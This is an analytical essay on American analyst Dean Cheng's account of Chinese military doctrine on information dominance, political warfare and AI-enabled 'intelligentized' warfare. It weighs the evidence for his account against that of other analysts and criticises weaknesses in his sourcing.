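# Dean Cheng on Chinese military thinking about AI and information warfare

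## Dean Cheng's career, sources and method

Dean Cheng is an American analyst of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Chinese Communist Party. He works mainly from the textbooks, teaching materials, dictionaries, encyclopaedias and journals that Chinese officers write for one another. He studies how the PLA expects to win wars by controlling information and, more recently, what artificial intelligence adds to that expectation. He set out his account at length in his book *Cyber Dragon* (2016) and has since updated it in reports and in testimony to Congress. Writing on the PLA tends not to distinguish between what PLA authors write, what a foreign analyst concludes from it, and what the PLA could do in a war. Cheng's evidence is strongest on what PLA authors write.

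Early in his career, Cheng covered international security and space at the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, and worked at Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence contractor. At the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research institute, he specialised in PLA doctrine and Chinese space capabilities. He then spent more than a decade at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, where he wrote *Cyber Dragon*. After Heritage he became a senior advisor to the China program at the U.S. Institute of Peace, a body that Congress founded, and he was still appearing on its podcast in November 2024. By 2026 he had moved to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. Its biography, *Dean Cheng, Senior Fellow*, lists him as a current senior fellow and does not mention the Institute of Peace.

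### The wars the PLA prepares for

The PLA last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. It has no experience of fighting with satellites, precision weapons and computer networks, so its officers study how other armies have done it. In testimony in February 2015, Cheng listed the conflicts they had studied: the 1973 Arab–Israeli War, the Falklands in 1982, the first Gulf War, NATO's intervention in the Balkans, the American campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Russia's wars along its own borders. He also named Syria in *PLA Perspectives on Network Warfare in "Informationized Local Wars"* (2022), his testimony to the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

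The conclusions go into the PLA's "military strategic guidelines", which direct how the PLA builds, plans and positions its forces. Cheng calls them the closest Chinese equivalent to the US National Military Strategy. The guidelines include a short formula for the kind of war the PLA should prepare for, which Cheng counted as having changed twice between 1993 and 2022. Every version keeps the phrase "local wars", meaning wars limited in area and aims rather than a world war.

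The 1993 formula, "local wars under modern, high-technology conditions", was a response to the shock of the 1991 Gulf War. In *Getting to Where the PLA Needs to Be*, Cheng (2019) listed for the commission what PLA authors meant by it. The quality of weapons now mattered as well as their number, because the side with better technology could set the scale and extent of the fighting. Battles would reach deep into each side's rear and continue around the clock, in all weather. Air combat, long-distance strikes and mobile operations would count for more. Command, control, communications and intelligence became paramount, as did the ability to interfere with the enemy's.

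The 1990s formula also required the services to fight together, though fairly loosely. A 2001 PLA textbook set four tests for a "joint campaign". At least two services had to take part, and each had to bring a large formation, such as a group army or a fleet. A single command had to lead the campaign and write one plan that everyone had to follow. The forces would still mostly work side by side in the same general area.

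After watching the wars in the Balkans and Afghanistan, the PLA moved to the concept of "local wars under informationized conditions". In 2022 Cheng dated this change to 2004, when a defence white paper used the phrase. In 2019 he noted that PLA writers were apparently discussing the idea by 1999, and cited the China specialist David Finkelstein for its official entry into the guidelines' vocabulary in 2002. PLA authors use "informationized" to mean more than "computerised". They mean the spread of information technology through weapons, logistics, intelligence, transport and the civilian economy until these are all connected. War then becomes a contest between two systems-of-systems, each made up of all the linked weapons, sensors, networks and commands that one side fights with, rather than between individual ships or even radar networks.

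This changed the meaning of joint operations. Cheng borrows an analogy from a 2002 article in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. The older kind of joint operation is like three whole eggs in a bowl, while the newer kind is like three eggs broken into the bowl, so that they partly mix. In the newer kind, forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the networks work under one command and share one picture of the battlefield.

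The third formula, "informationized local wars", came in 2015. It makes information part of the war's name rather than a condition under which the war takes place. Cheng reads the three formulas as a narrowing of focus from high technology in general to information technology as the centre of military power. He ties the last step to "new circumstances" that PLA authors describe: big data and cloud computing, industries remade by networking and AI, and weapons with more processing power of their own. He explains this step in less detail than the other two, and describes its military result as a further deepening of trends already under way. The change from the first formula to the second looks much larger. A later goal, "intelligentized" warfare, adds AI and autonomous systems to the list.

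Cheng reports some specific lessons that the PLA drew from other countries' wars. PLA authors noticed, for example, that American-led forces in Iraq shared information among ground, naval and air units far better in 2003 than in 1991. But the coalitions that fought Iraq and Serbia had overwhelming advantages, including in information. A war against the United States would look different, which limits what the PLA can learn from these cases. Some PLA analysts seem aware of this, since they expect control of information in a more even fight to be local and temporary.

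### *Cyber Dragon*

*Cyber Dragon* came out in November 2016 from Praeger, at 304 pages, in a series called *Changing Face of War* (libraries often date it 2017). In his own description of the book, Cheng complains that people discussed Chinese hacking without reference to Chinese doctrine and strategy. Most accounts of a cyber intrusion cover who broke in and what they took, but Cheng wanted to explain the Chinese state's motives. His answer was that intrusions, along with propaganda and other political warfare, serve a larger strategy of gaining "information dominance", which means being able to gather, move and use information while the enemy cannot.

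The order of the eight chapters in *Cyber Dragon* (2017), as listed in a library record, follows from that aim. Cheng begins with how Chinese views of information have evolved and with the modern PLA, then spends a chapter on how the Party keeps control at home amid an information revolution. He does not reach information warfare proper until the fourth chapter. Chapters on information operations, space and military organisation follow, and the last covers future warfare and its implications for the United States. A separate chapter on space is unusual for a book with "cyber" in the title, but less surprising given that Cheng had specialised in Chinese space capabilities.

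At the launch of *Cyber Dragon* on 20 March 2017 (Heritage Foundation, 2017), Cheng said that for China cyber "is a distinct subset of information operations" (USNI News, 2017). If that is right, an analyst who watches only computer networks will miss most of China's information operations.

In *Information Dominance between War and Peace* (2018), a review in an intelligence studies journal, Donna Artusy and David Gioe welcome the book as an aid to "distilling and explaining" the Chinese approach to cyberspace and information warfare. They also write that China's naval build-up is visible to anyone with satellite pictures, whereas its efforts in cyberspace are harder to see from the air and harder to discern from doctrinal and bureaucratic developments. This is a slight difficulty for Cheng's method, which relies on studying doctrine.

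### What PLA texts can and cannot tell an analyst

One reason to read Chinese military doctrine is that senior officers study it. Joel Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief, describes the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* as a core textbook for senior PLA officers on how to plan and conduct wars at the strategic level. Foreigners who read it learn what Chinese generals have been taught to think and the vocabulary they will use. Outsiders have few other ways to learn this.

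The alternative to reading the PLA's textbooks is usually guesswork. Lyle Morris, a China specialist at the Asia Society who previously worked at RAND and the Department of Defense, gives an example in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (2026). He recalls wargames in which American colleagues playing China resorted early to extreme measures, such as attacks on Japanese or Philippine civilians or even a pre-emptive nuclear strike on American targets. The players had imagined what Americans would do in China's place, whereas the PLA's textbooks and historical record both suggest a much more calculated approach to escalation. This is a good argument for Cheng's kind of work, even if the textbooks, which Morris calls "guideposts, not predictors", are not accurate forecasts.

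But the main PLA texts are old. Morris regards the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* as the most authoritative available, and PLA contacts have suggested to him that no new edition is coming. *The Science of Campaigns*, the main textbook on running campaigns, dates from 2006. Most of the service-level texts and dictionaries predate the reorganisation that began at the end of 2015, when the PLA replaced its seven military regions with five joint commands. The PLA issued new guidelines on joint operations in November 2020 but has not made them public. Cheng had to reconstruct their content from a press conference and newspaper commentary, so he hedges with phrases such as "apparently" and "expected to".

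Morris and Wuthnow differ somewhat on how much the 2020 textbook helps. Wuthnow found new detail in it on wartime political work, AI concepts, logistics and large-scale war. Morris says it mostly repeats earlier thinking and came out too early to draw on the war in Ukraine after 2022. Both can be true of a revised textbook. Morris seems to overstate how dated *The Science of Campaigns* is when he says it came before the Party's decision to pursue informationized warfare. By Cheng's dates, the PLA had adopted that language two to four years before the book came out in 2006, and Cheng quotes the book on space as a vital battleground.

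Cheng's 2019 testimony cites more than twenty Chinese books, none published after 2015. Its sections on electronic and network warfare rely on books published mostly between 2007 and 2013. Cheng writes about what "the PLA" thinks in the present tense whether his source is a 2007 textbook or a 2017 journal article, so readers have to check the footnotes to find out which decade a given belief comes from. The age of a source matters more for claims about organisation or new technology than for basic definitions, which change slowly.

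Newer material is getting harder to find. In February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules restricting what people may publish online about military matters. According to Morris, the leading journal *China Military Science* appears to be no longer available to the public, and the air force and navy newspapers became unavailable to foreign readers some years ago. The US government also closed off its translations of foreign media in stages, ending the main service for universities and libraries in 2013. Cheng found the article with the three eggs through that translation programme. Morris wants Congress to move the programme to the Library of Congress and reopen it to vetted researchers.

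*The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, notes that many key documents are secret and treats Chinese analyses and media reports above all as communication with the Party leadership or on its behalf. That warning probably applies more to newspaper articles and press conferences than to a dictionary of military terms, all of which Cheng uses. The military's books also reveal little about the politicians who would decide on war. At the launch of *Cyber Dragon*, Phillip Saunders of the US National Defense University said that "we know little about how civilian leaders think about this", according to USNI News.

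Textbooks are weakest as evidence of ability, because an army can teach joint operations for twenty years and still do them badly. Analysts who want to know how well the PLA would fight look at other evidence. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, drew on firsthand accounts from military operators and officials in the United States, Japan, India, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to physical preparations such as civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, dozens of hardened air bases and a fast-growing missile force. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, describes a wide spectrum of opinion among PLA specialists. At one end are those who think the force cannot overcome its cultural and organisational problems.

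The last difficulty is Cheng's handling of his sources. He often repeats factual claims from PLA texts without checking them. In 2019 he related, from a Chinese teaching text, that Serbian hackers had penetrated the networks of the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* and of Britain's weather service during the Balkan wars, and had affected air operations. He attributed the story to Chinese authors but did not indicate whether it was true. A clearer case is his December 2025 testimony to Congress, in which he repeated a figure of 140 million square kilometres for the area of the 1991 Gulf War. That is close to the entire land surface of the Earth and more than three hundred times the size of Iraq. Someone may have misconverted 1.4 million, because Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, but that is only a guess. In the same testimony he cited a 2018 article to support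 a statement about the situation in 2025.

The damage to Cheng's main purpose is limited. If PLA officers learn from a textbook that a small country hacked an American carrier, that belief may shape what they try to do, whether or not the hack happened. The passage is a problem when Cheng, or someone quoting him, uses it as evidence about the war itself or about what Chinese forces can do today.

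## How the PLA expects to win by controlling information

In his June 2019 testimony, Cheng explained why PLA authors think information is decisive in newer, more integrated joint operations. Forces from different services can act together only if they share a picture of the battlefield that shows the enemy and each other. They need networks to collect the data for that picture and deliver it to everyone who needs it. Each side will therefore attack the other's networks from the start. The side whose system-of-systems stays better connected will win, even if both suffer heavy damage.

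### The shared picture

PLA authors expect the shared picture to reach commanders in close to real time and to be accurate down to single units, including how far each can move in a given period and how good its troops are. It would draw on sensors in every domain, open sources and cyber intelligence. At a February 2022 hearing, published as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), Cheng added political, financial and economic data to the list. Processors built into the sensors and weapons would filter the incoming data, which is one use for AI.

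Commanders with such a picture could spot a weakness, send the forces best placed to exploit it, and strike from several directions at once. They could attack across the whole depth of a theatre instead of advancing line by line. PLA authors hope to paralyse the enemy this way, without having to wear down its forces.

Some of this looks optimistic. In Cheng's reading, Chinese analysts seem to assume that more data means more accurate data, partly because an enemy trying to hide would have to fool many kinds of sensors consistently. PLA analysts also seem to think that future communications networks will be secure. Yet they regard networks as the enemy's great weakness, and it is not obvious why their own would be much safer. Cheng does not try to reconcile these two beliefs about networks.

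### Why PLA authors favour the offensive

PLA authors define information dominance as handling information faster and more precisely than the enemy at a particular time and in a particular space. A 2012 PLA teaching text treats it as a prerequisite for every other kind of dominance, because air, naval, land and space forces all need information to operate at full strength.

An enemy without working networks still has its ships and brigades but, in Cheng's paraphrase, falls back to an "Industrial Age capacity". The examples are Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, whose forces supposedly suffered relatively few casualties but still could not affect the outcome. This description fits the Iraqi army poorly, since it lost thousands of soldiers. The broader point, that units can survive and be of little use, is more plausible.

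A 2005 study guide from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, advises officers to stress the offensive more in the information domain than on land, at sea or in the air. Defenders cannot foresee every route into their networks, and a technologically weaker side will miss more of them. If it only defends, the stronger side can keep trying until an attack succeeds. Attacking the stronger side's networks takes away some of its initiative and forces it to protect its own systems. PLA authors therefore recommend that even the weaker side attack, partly to defend itself.

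The PLA expects information dominance between roughly equal opponents to be local and temporary because networks are too widespread and resilient for either side to keep the other's down permanently. A weaker side can still concentrate on one place, open a gap there and send its forces through before the enemy recovers. This is a more modest ambition than the term "information dominance" suggests, and probably a more realistic one. It also gives both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis, which is dangerous if either misreads the other.

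### Signals, data and satellites

Electronic warfare is the struggle over the electromagnetic spectrum, from very low radio frequencies through visible light to ultraviolet. Its targets include radars, radios, navigation signals and weapon guidance systems. PLA authors think it matters more than it used to because so much of a modern weapon is electronic. One estimated that electronics made up about a fifth of the cost of a warship, a third of the cost of a military aircraft and two-thirds of the cost of a satellite. Cheng takes these figures from a 2009 book, so they may well be out of date.

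The PLA defines electronic warfare broadly. It includes jamming, artillery fire or bombing that destroys a transmitter, and attacks on communications cables. PLA authors expect whole campaigns to depend on it, whereas armies have often used it for smaller jobs, such as jamming radars during a single bombing raid. They also worry about interference from the PLA's own equipment. With so many sensors and radios on one battlefield, a joint command has to allocate frequencies or its units will jam each other.

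Network warfare targets data. The Chinese term is close to "cyberwar", but Cheng told the commission in 2022 that "network warfare" is a better translation, because the targets go beyond computer networks to command, intelligence and air defence networks. Network warfare includes reconnaissance of other countries' networks as well as attack and defence. PLA authors disagree on whether network space is a domain of its own or includes the electromagnetic spectrum.

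The disagreement may not matter much in practice, since the PLA intends to use both kinds of attack together, in what it calls integrated network and electronic warfare. According to a 2013 teaching text, electronic warfare attacks the "signal layer" by drowning out the enemy's signals with electromagnetic energy, while network warfare attacks the "information layer" by sending disruptive data into the enemy's systems. Neither can disrupt a whole system-of-systems alone. PLA authors also write about combining network attack with firepower, so a missile strike on a server farm or command post is part of the same effort as a computer virus.

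The targets are both military and civilian. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which Cheng cites, lists national and military decision-makers, strategic early warning systems and military information networks, as well as financial, energy and transport networks.

PLA authors value space mainly for the information it provides: global warning and surveillance, long-distance communications, and the positioning data that guides missiles to targets over the horizon. In his December 2025 testimony, Cheng repeated a PLA estimate that satellites supplied 90 percent of American strategic intelligence in the 1991 Gulf War. Whether or not the figure is accurate, an officer who believes it will expect attacks on satellites to hurt the United States badly. PLA authors have also studied Russia's dependence on satellites, and they expect space to be among the first places where fighting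 breaks out.

To see how the parts work together, suppose a satellite sends the positions of distant targets to a warship through a ground station.

- Electronic warfare units could jam the ship's receiver, so that the signal does not get through.
- Network warfare units could break into the ground station and alter the data, so that the signal arrives but the positions are wrong.
- Space warfare units could disable the satellite.
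- A missile could destroy the ground station.

Each attack has limits. The crew may get around jamming by changing frequency, or switch to another satellite if they lose one. False data works only while they trust the link. The attacks can also interfere with each other, because an attacker who jams a link can no longer use it to feed the ship false positions. Someone has to choose which attack to use, which is a practical argument for putting all these units under one command.

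China has tested anti-satellite weapons as well as writing about them. Cheng lists a 2007 test that destroyed one of China's own weather satellites, a 2010 test in which two small Chinese satellites apparently bumped each other, and a 2013 test of a weapon that seemed able to threaten satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where many communications and early warning satellites sit. By 2019 American intelligence had concluded that PLA units were already equipped with anti-satellite weapons. This record is much better evidence of ability than a textbook, though destroying one cooperative target in peacetime is easier than disrupting an enemy's whole network of satellites.

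### Coercion before a war

PLA authors also hope to use these forces without a full-scale war. The Chinese word *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", covers both stopping an opponent from acting and forcing it to act. "Space deterrence" therefore means using space forces to get something from an opponent, such as an American decision not to help Taiwan, rather than keeping the peace in space. In *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence*, Cheng (2018) linked China's growing interest in space deterrence to the growth of its space capabilities and the greater military importance of space.

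In December 2025 Cheng described four steps of space deterrence. China could display or test space weapons, then hold military exercises in space, then deploy more space forces, and finally use its weapons against an opponent's satellites. A 2016 article by an Academy of Military Science researcher, which Cheng presented to the commission in 2022, describes similar steps for networks. They start with publicised tests of new technology, continue with displays of equipment and exercises, and end with real attacks, such as disrupting email, sending floods of text messages and hitting the power grid.

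Cheng calls the network ladder "possible" because it rests mainly on one article. He adds that China might attack a third country's networks in a limited way to impress its main opponent. The top step is the most worrying in both versions, because a Chinese commander might intend a strike on a satellite or a power grid as a warning, but the target country could easily take it for the start of a war.

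### The three warfares

All these attacks depend on how people react to them. In 2022 Cheng told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the PLA counts the person reading the screen as part of the network. If officers stop believing their emails, an intrusion has done damage even if the computers still work. This links network attacks to the "three warfares" (psychological, public opinion and legal warfare). The PLA included the three warfares in its political work regulations in 2003 and updated those regulations in 2010.

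Psychological warfare aims to weaken an opponent's ability and will to make decisions. *Winning Without Fighting* (Cheng 2013) describes targets ranging from national leaders to individual soldiers and clerks, in friendly and neutral countries as well as enemy ones. In wartime the PLA would try to spread confusion, fear and exhaustion, and to divide the enemy's population from its leaders. In peacetime it works more slowly, trying to shape a future opponent's assumptions, for example by displaying Chinese strength, and studying which messages might work later. PLA authors advise building on what the target already believes, because people more readily accept a lie that fits their expectations. Cheng thinks that Chinese probing of foreign computer networks also has a psychological effect, because it makes people doubt that their systems are safe. That effect is plausible, but ordinary espionage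 would explain the probing just as well.

Public opinion warfare uses news, films, books and the internet to keep up support at home, weaken the enemy's will and win over third countries. PLA authors see it as a constant activity and stress getting a message out first. Cheng (2012), in *Winning Without Fighting*, suggests that the worldwide expansion of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and of its state television is part of the peacetime preparation. China would have other reasons to want an international news service, so the expansion is not conclusive evidence.

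According to the same paper, some PLA authors concluded that the US government had used CNN and NBC to influence opinion about the 2003 Iraq war, and that American media were under official control. Cheng calls this a fundamental misreading of the press. The PLA may still have drawn a workable lesson from it, which was to build up media that the Chinese state does control.

The PLA uses legal warfare to present China's actions as lawful and its opponent's as unlawful, so that officials, soldiers and the public in enemy and neutral countries doubt whether they should resist. In a separate paper, *Winning Without Fighting*, Cheng (2012) describes it as an offensive weapon for seizing the political initiative. A 2004 PLA training text, published in translation by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute in May 2026, supports that description. According to The Washington Times (2026),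 the text tells officers to begin legal warfare before the fighting, manage it during operations and use it afterwards to consolidate the result. The text also recommends using an enemy's own courts.

Smith (2025) distinguishes the legal warfare China already practises from what it would do in a war, and warns that legal warfare could prepare the way for an American or allied defeat before anyone fires a shot. That seems a lot to expect of legal arguments. It is easier to believe that legal doubts might delay an ally's permission to use its bases, and a delay of a few days could matter in a war over Taiwan.

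PLA authors expect media, psychological and legal warfare to work together. Media campaigns carry the legal and psychological messages, psychological research helps choose the audience, and legal arguments supply some of the content.

More recently, PLA writers have discussed the "cognitive domain", which treats people's perceptions, beliefs and decisions as a battlefield. The three warfares are methods that take effect in this domain, as does any other action that changes what people think. The Watch (2023), a US military magazine, reported that the PLA ranks cognitive warfare equally with warfare on land, at sea and in the air. It also reported four social media tactics from a *PLA Daily* article: disturbing information, competing over the narrative, blacking out public opinion and blocking information. All four fit within public opinion warfare as Cheng described it in 2012, so the newer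 term may have changed the status of these activities more than their content.

Cheng mostly uses the older vocabulary. In 2013 he wrote of an opponent's "cognitive capacities", and in 2022 he included "human cognition and interpretation" among the things that integrated network and electronic warfare involves. He did not use the term "cognitive domain" in his 2022 opening statement or written testimony. His work discusses much of the same subject matter, but it is a poor guide to what PLA authors mean by the newer term.

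### The rise and end of the Strategic Support Force

For eight years the PLA had an organisation that closely matched Cheng's account, the Strategic Support Force. It combined the PLA's space, network and electronic warfare units with Base 311, a unit for the "three warfares" (psychological, public opinion and legal). In 2019 Cheng wrote that the merger was consistent with an effort to secure information dominance. By 2022 he was calling the force "very much the PLA's Information Warfare Force" and a truly innovative approach. The United States divided the same work among Space Command, Cyber Command and the individual services.

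John Chen, an analyst who testified beside Cheng in 2022, agreed about the force's purpose but was less sure that it could achieve it. He asked the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to imagine the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to panic buying of petrol in the United States, with a state behind it and a disinformation campaign to spread the panic. Such an operation would need experienced planners, deep knowledge of the target society and the freedom to adapt quickly. But PLA instructors wanted the highest civilian leaders to decide whether to use strategic cyberattacks. Chen thought such tight control might hinder an operation of this kind, though he warned against relying on that.

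On 19 April 2024 the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force. C4ISRNET's *China dissolves Strategic Support Force focused on cyber and space* (2024) reported that a new Information Support Force replaced it the same day and reported directly to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces. The new force's first commander had been a deputy commander of the old one. The space and cyber units became separate arms. According to NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the creation of the Strategic Support Force was the only military reform of the Xi Jinping era that China had overturned. PLA sources did not explain why the force was dissolved.

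According to Cheng, the PLA carried out the merger because it wanted one organisation to win information dominance. The split does not necessarily mean that the PLA has given up that goal. Dahm (2024), in *A Disturbance in the Force*, regards the new arrangement as a refinement that still reflects the PLA's emphasis on controlling information. The Strategist's *‘Four services and four arms’ lifts CCP control over information warfare* notes that the split removed a layer of bureaucracy and gave the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, direct control of the three new arms. Kelkar, in *Xi Jinping’s Information Support Force*, attributes the split to the PLA's trouble getting space, cyber and electronic warfare to work together, but says the PLA remains committed to solving the problem.

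These explanations are compatible, and without a statement from the PLA it is hard to choose between them. But the episode weakens Cheng's argument that the merger supports his reading of PLA doctrine. If a merger and a split are both consistent with the pursuit of information dominance, neither is strong evidence for it. The case for his reading has to rest on the PLA's writings, equipment and training.

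### Whether the PLA can fight this way

*Peace Disease*, published in November 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most direct test of Cheng's account against Chinese abilities. Jones and colleagues find that the PLA has improved in almost every area, and that its standing joint commands will help its services fight together. They still expect it to struggle with joint operations in a major war, because commanders also have to change their habits and culture.

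Several of the weaknesses they describe bear on the shared picture. The PLA could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance, and which fast-moving information is supposed to make possible. Units also have two leaders, a military commander and a political commissar, who may disagree or slow each other down. A network that delivers a warning in seconds is of little use if the two then take an hour to agree on a response. China's leaders have also purged many operational commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission. Corruption is another problem, since falsified training and maintenance records would give commanders a false picture of their own forces.

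Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, to correct studies that dwell on China's strengths, and they acknowledge that every military, including the American one, would face serious difficulties in such a war. Their findings are forecasts too, because the PLA has not fought a war of this kind. They recommend that the United States attack PLA networks aggressively with long-range weapons and space, cyber and electronic warfare, to create uncertainty and set Chinese commanders and commissars against each other. PLA authors plan a very similar attack on the Americans.

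## Where AI fits in Cheng's account

Cheng has said much less about AI than about networks, satellites or propaganda. His main statements on it come from testimony in 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2025, and most are a paragraph or shorter. He treats AI mainly as a tool for handling information. Other analysts think the PLA expects AI to change the character of war, and if they are right, Cheng's older work is a weaker guide to what comes next.

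### Cheng's statements from 2018 to 2025

In July 2017 the Chinese government issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Plan, which aims to make China a major centre of AI research and applications by 2030. Cheng (2018) cited the plan in *China's S&T and Innovation Efforts*, his written testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee. He also argued that China's censorship system, including the "Great Firewall" that blocks foreign websites, was likely to be "a major facilitator" of AI. Censors already used AI as a first filter for messages, and the planned "social credit score" would require even more monitoring.

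Cheng did not explain how this would work. Presumably censors buy a lot of software that analyzes text and images, and their decisions give developers examples to train it on. That should help with AI for surveillance and language, but it is less clear how data from deleted messages would help with guiding a missile to a ship.

*China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019), the House Armed Services Committee's published record of the hearing, includes a broader version of the argument from another witness, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Scharre said that China's hundreds of millions of internet users, many of whom banked by phone, gave its AI companies a pool of data on human behaviour. William Carter of CSIS pointed out that American companies collect data worldwide. Facebook alone had more than two billion users, while China had 1.4 billion people.

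Cheng also connected AI with drones, which perform better with better AI and send back data. He noted that the Chinese company DJI dominated the consumer drone market and had apparently collected sound, images and flight data from hundreds of thousands of its drones around the world.

In his spoken statement, Cheng sorted technologies by what they do with information. Satellites help gather it, 5G networks help transmit it, and quantum encryption protects it. He put AI under "information exploitation", along with virtual and augmented reality. He gave AI no special place among the many aids to information dominance.

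Cheng was more specific in his June 2019 testimony, where he used the term "intelligent information processing" for the filtering that PLA authors want sensors and weapons to do themselves. Each user would get information suited to their job, and planners could match the type and number of weapons to each target. But the Chinese book he cites for this dates from 2011, before the recent boom in machine learning, so "intelligent" may have meant little more than having a good processor on board.

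Cheng's fullest statement on AI is from February 2022. The PLA had long aimed to become "fully mechanized and fully informationized", and had now added a third goal, which he translated as "intelligence-ization". According to PLA analyses he described, AI, big data and cloud computing had together produced "essentially a military scientific revolution". This would require new theories, new forms of operation and perhaps another reorganisation.

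Cheng's own reading was much narrower than the grand language he took from a 2018 article on a Chinese news site. He wrote that the new goal "would seem to focus on" letting weapons and platforms process more data themselves, to cope with the amount flowing through the networks. That sounds more like a useful upgrade than a revolution. Cheng may have discounted the article's language, but he did not say so.

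In December 2025, Cheng noted that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* treats AI as a new domain, but he still gave "informationized local wars" as the PLA's current formula.

Cheng does not appear to have written about people losing control of AI. At the 2018 hearing, Representative Jim Langevin mentioned Elon Musk's warning that AI was an existential threat and asked how to ensure that other countries developed it responsibly. Cheng instead discussed who should write the rules. He wanted companies and other groups to have a say as well as governments, but said that China wanted only states to regulate the internet.

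### What PLA authors mean by intelligentized warfare

In a 2017 speech to the Party Congress, Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization". *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defines the term broadly as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence. That could cover anything from drone swarms to software for ordering spare parts. Three ideas come up repeatedly in PLA writing on the subject, though authors do not always combine them in the same way.

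One use of AI is to speed up decisions. AI would sort reports from the battlefield, recommend a response and perhaps carry it out before the enemy could react. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, took the title of *Battlefield Singularity* from a Chinese idea that this might lead to a "singularity", when fighting would become too fast for human minds to keep up.

PLA authors also expect more autonomous weapons, including swarms of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each needing a pilot. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26*, PLA strategists expect autonomous systems to dominate future conflicts with minimal human intervention.

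The remaining idea is to attack the enemy's judgement, both human and artificial. Attacks on human judgement overlap with the cognitive domain and the three warfares, while attacks on AI are newer. According to the AFPC briefing, PLA strategists see protecting their own AI while compromising the enemy's as a key to victory.

At the 2018 hearing, Scharre gave an example of how someone might attack an AI system. If airport security used AI to recognise dangerous objects in luggage, a person who found a weakness in the system might trick it into letting a bomb through. This differs from the network attacks that Cheng describes, because the attacker does not have to break into anything or alter any data on its way to the user. A military equivalent would be a decoy that fools target-recognition software but would not fool a person.

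### A deeper version of the same war, or a new one

Cheng has never set out a theory of AI in war, but his statements on it are consistent. In his view, AI deepens trends already under way and makes informationized war more effective.

Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, saw a larger break. The US military had an early lead in the technologies of information-age warfare, but she thought AI would probably be integral to future war and that neither the United States nor China could count on leading in it. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, goes further, finding a "decisive doctrinal turn" in the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that in Mayer's reading makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Cheng cites the same textbook for his much narrower description.

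The two readings of the textbook conflict less than they seem to, because an armed force can prepare for one kind of war while expecting another to replace it. Mayer describes the future war that the textbook teaches officers to expect, and Cheng quotes the formula for what the PLA should prepare for now.

Official Chinese language also suggests overlap. CSET describes mechanization, informationization and intelligentization as successive phases that often overlap. In September 2020, C4ISRNET's *China moves toward new 'intelligentized' approach to warfare, says Pentagon* reported that China was "moving away" from its informationized approach. Less than three months later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said new joint operations guidelines would help the PLA speed up all three processes and merge them. The article was based on the Pentagon's annual report, which may have been worded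 more carefully than the article's opening line. Either way, "moving away" is misleading if the PLA is still building the networks its AI will use.

*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) also connects the phases to Chinese scholars' older idea of modern war as "systems confrontation", which a side wins through "systems destruction warfare". This idea is close to the contest between systems-of-systems in Cheng's account, and it suggests that Chinese thinkers have fitted AI into an existing theory of victory.

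If AI mainly deepens informationized war, Cheng's older sources remain useful, and an enemy's networks remain the best target because AI can do little without sensor data. Trouble with joint operations would also limit how much the PLA gains from AI.

Cheng does not discuss how even the modest use of AI he describes could weaken a central claim in his account of PLA thinking, that the better-connected side has an advantage. A missile that can recognise a ship for itself relies less on links to satellites and ground stations in the last part of its flight, so jamming those links achieves less. If enough weapons work this way, the advantage of being better connected may shrink.

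If AI brings a new stage of war, an existing lead in satellites and networks matters less. A country could have the better network and still lose because its software was slower or easier to fool. Armed forces would have to protect their AI models and training data as carefully as their command posts. Commanders might also have to let machines choose targets because waiting for a person would take too long. That would make the PLA's ideas about coercion riskier, because a limited strike on a satellite works as a warning only if the other side has time to recognise it as one.

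So far, the evidence about equipment mostly favours Cheng's reading. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that weapons China described or advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. She also thought it was hard to judge how sophisticated they were.

Newer evidence shows a wider range of weapons but does not settle the question. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted on the website QOSHE, three CSET analysts describe the September 2025 military parade in Beijing, where the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets meant to fly beside piloted ones. A parade shows what the PLA wants people to think it will fight with, but not how well a drone finds its target while being jammed.

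The PLA's networks may be changing faster than its weapons. A "kill web" combines data from aircraft, ships, ground forces and satellites so that commanders can find and strike distant targets quickly. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, warning that over the past year China had added AI to its kill web "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined".

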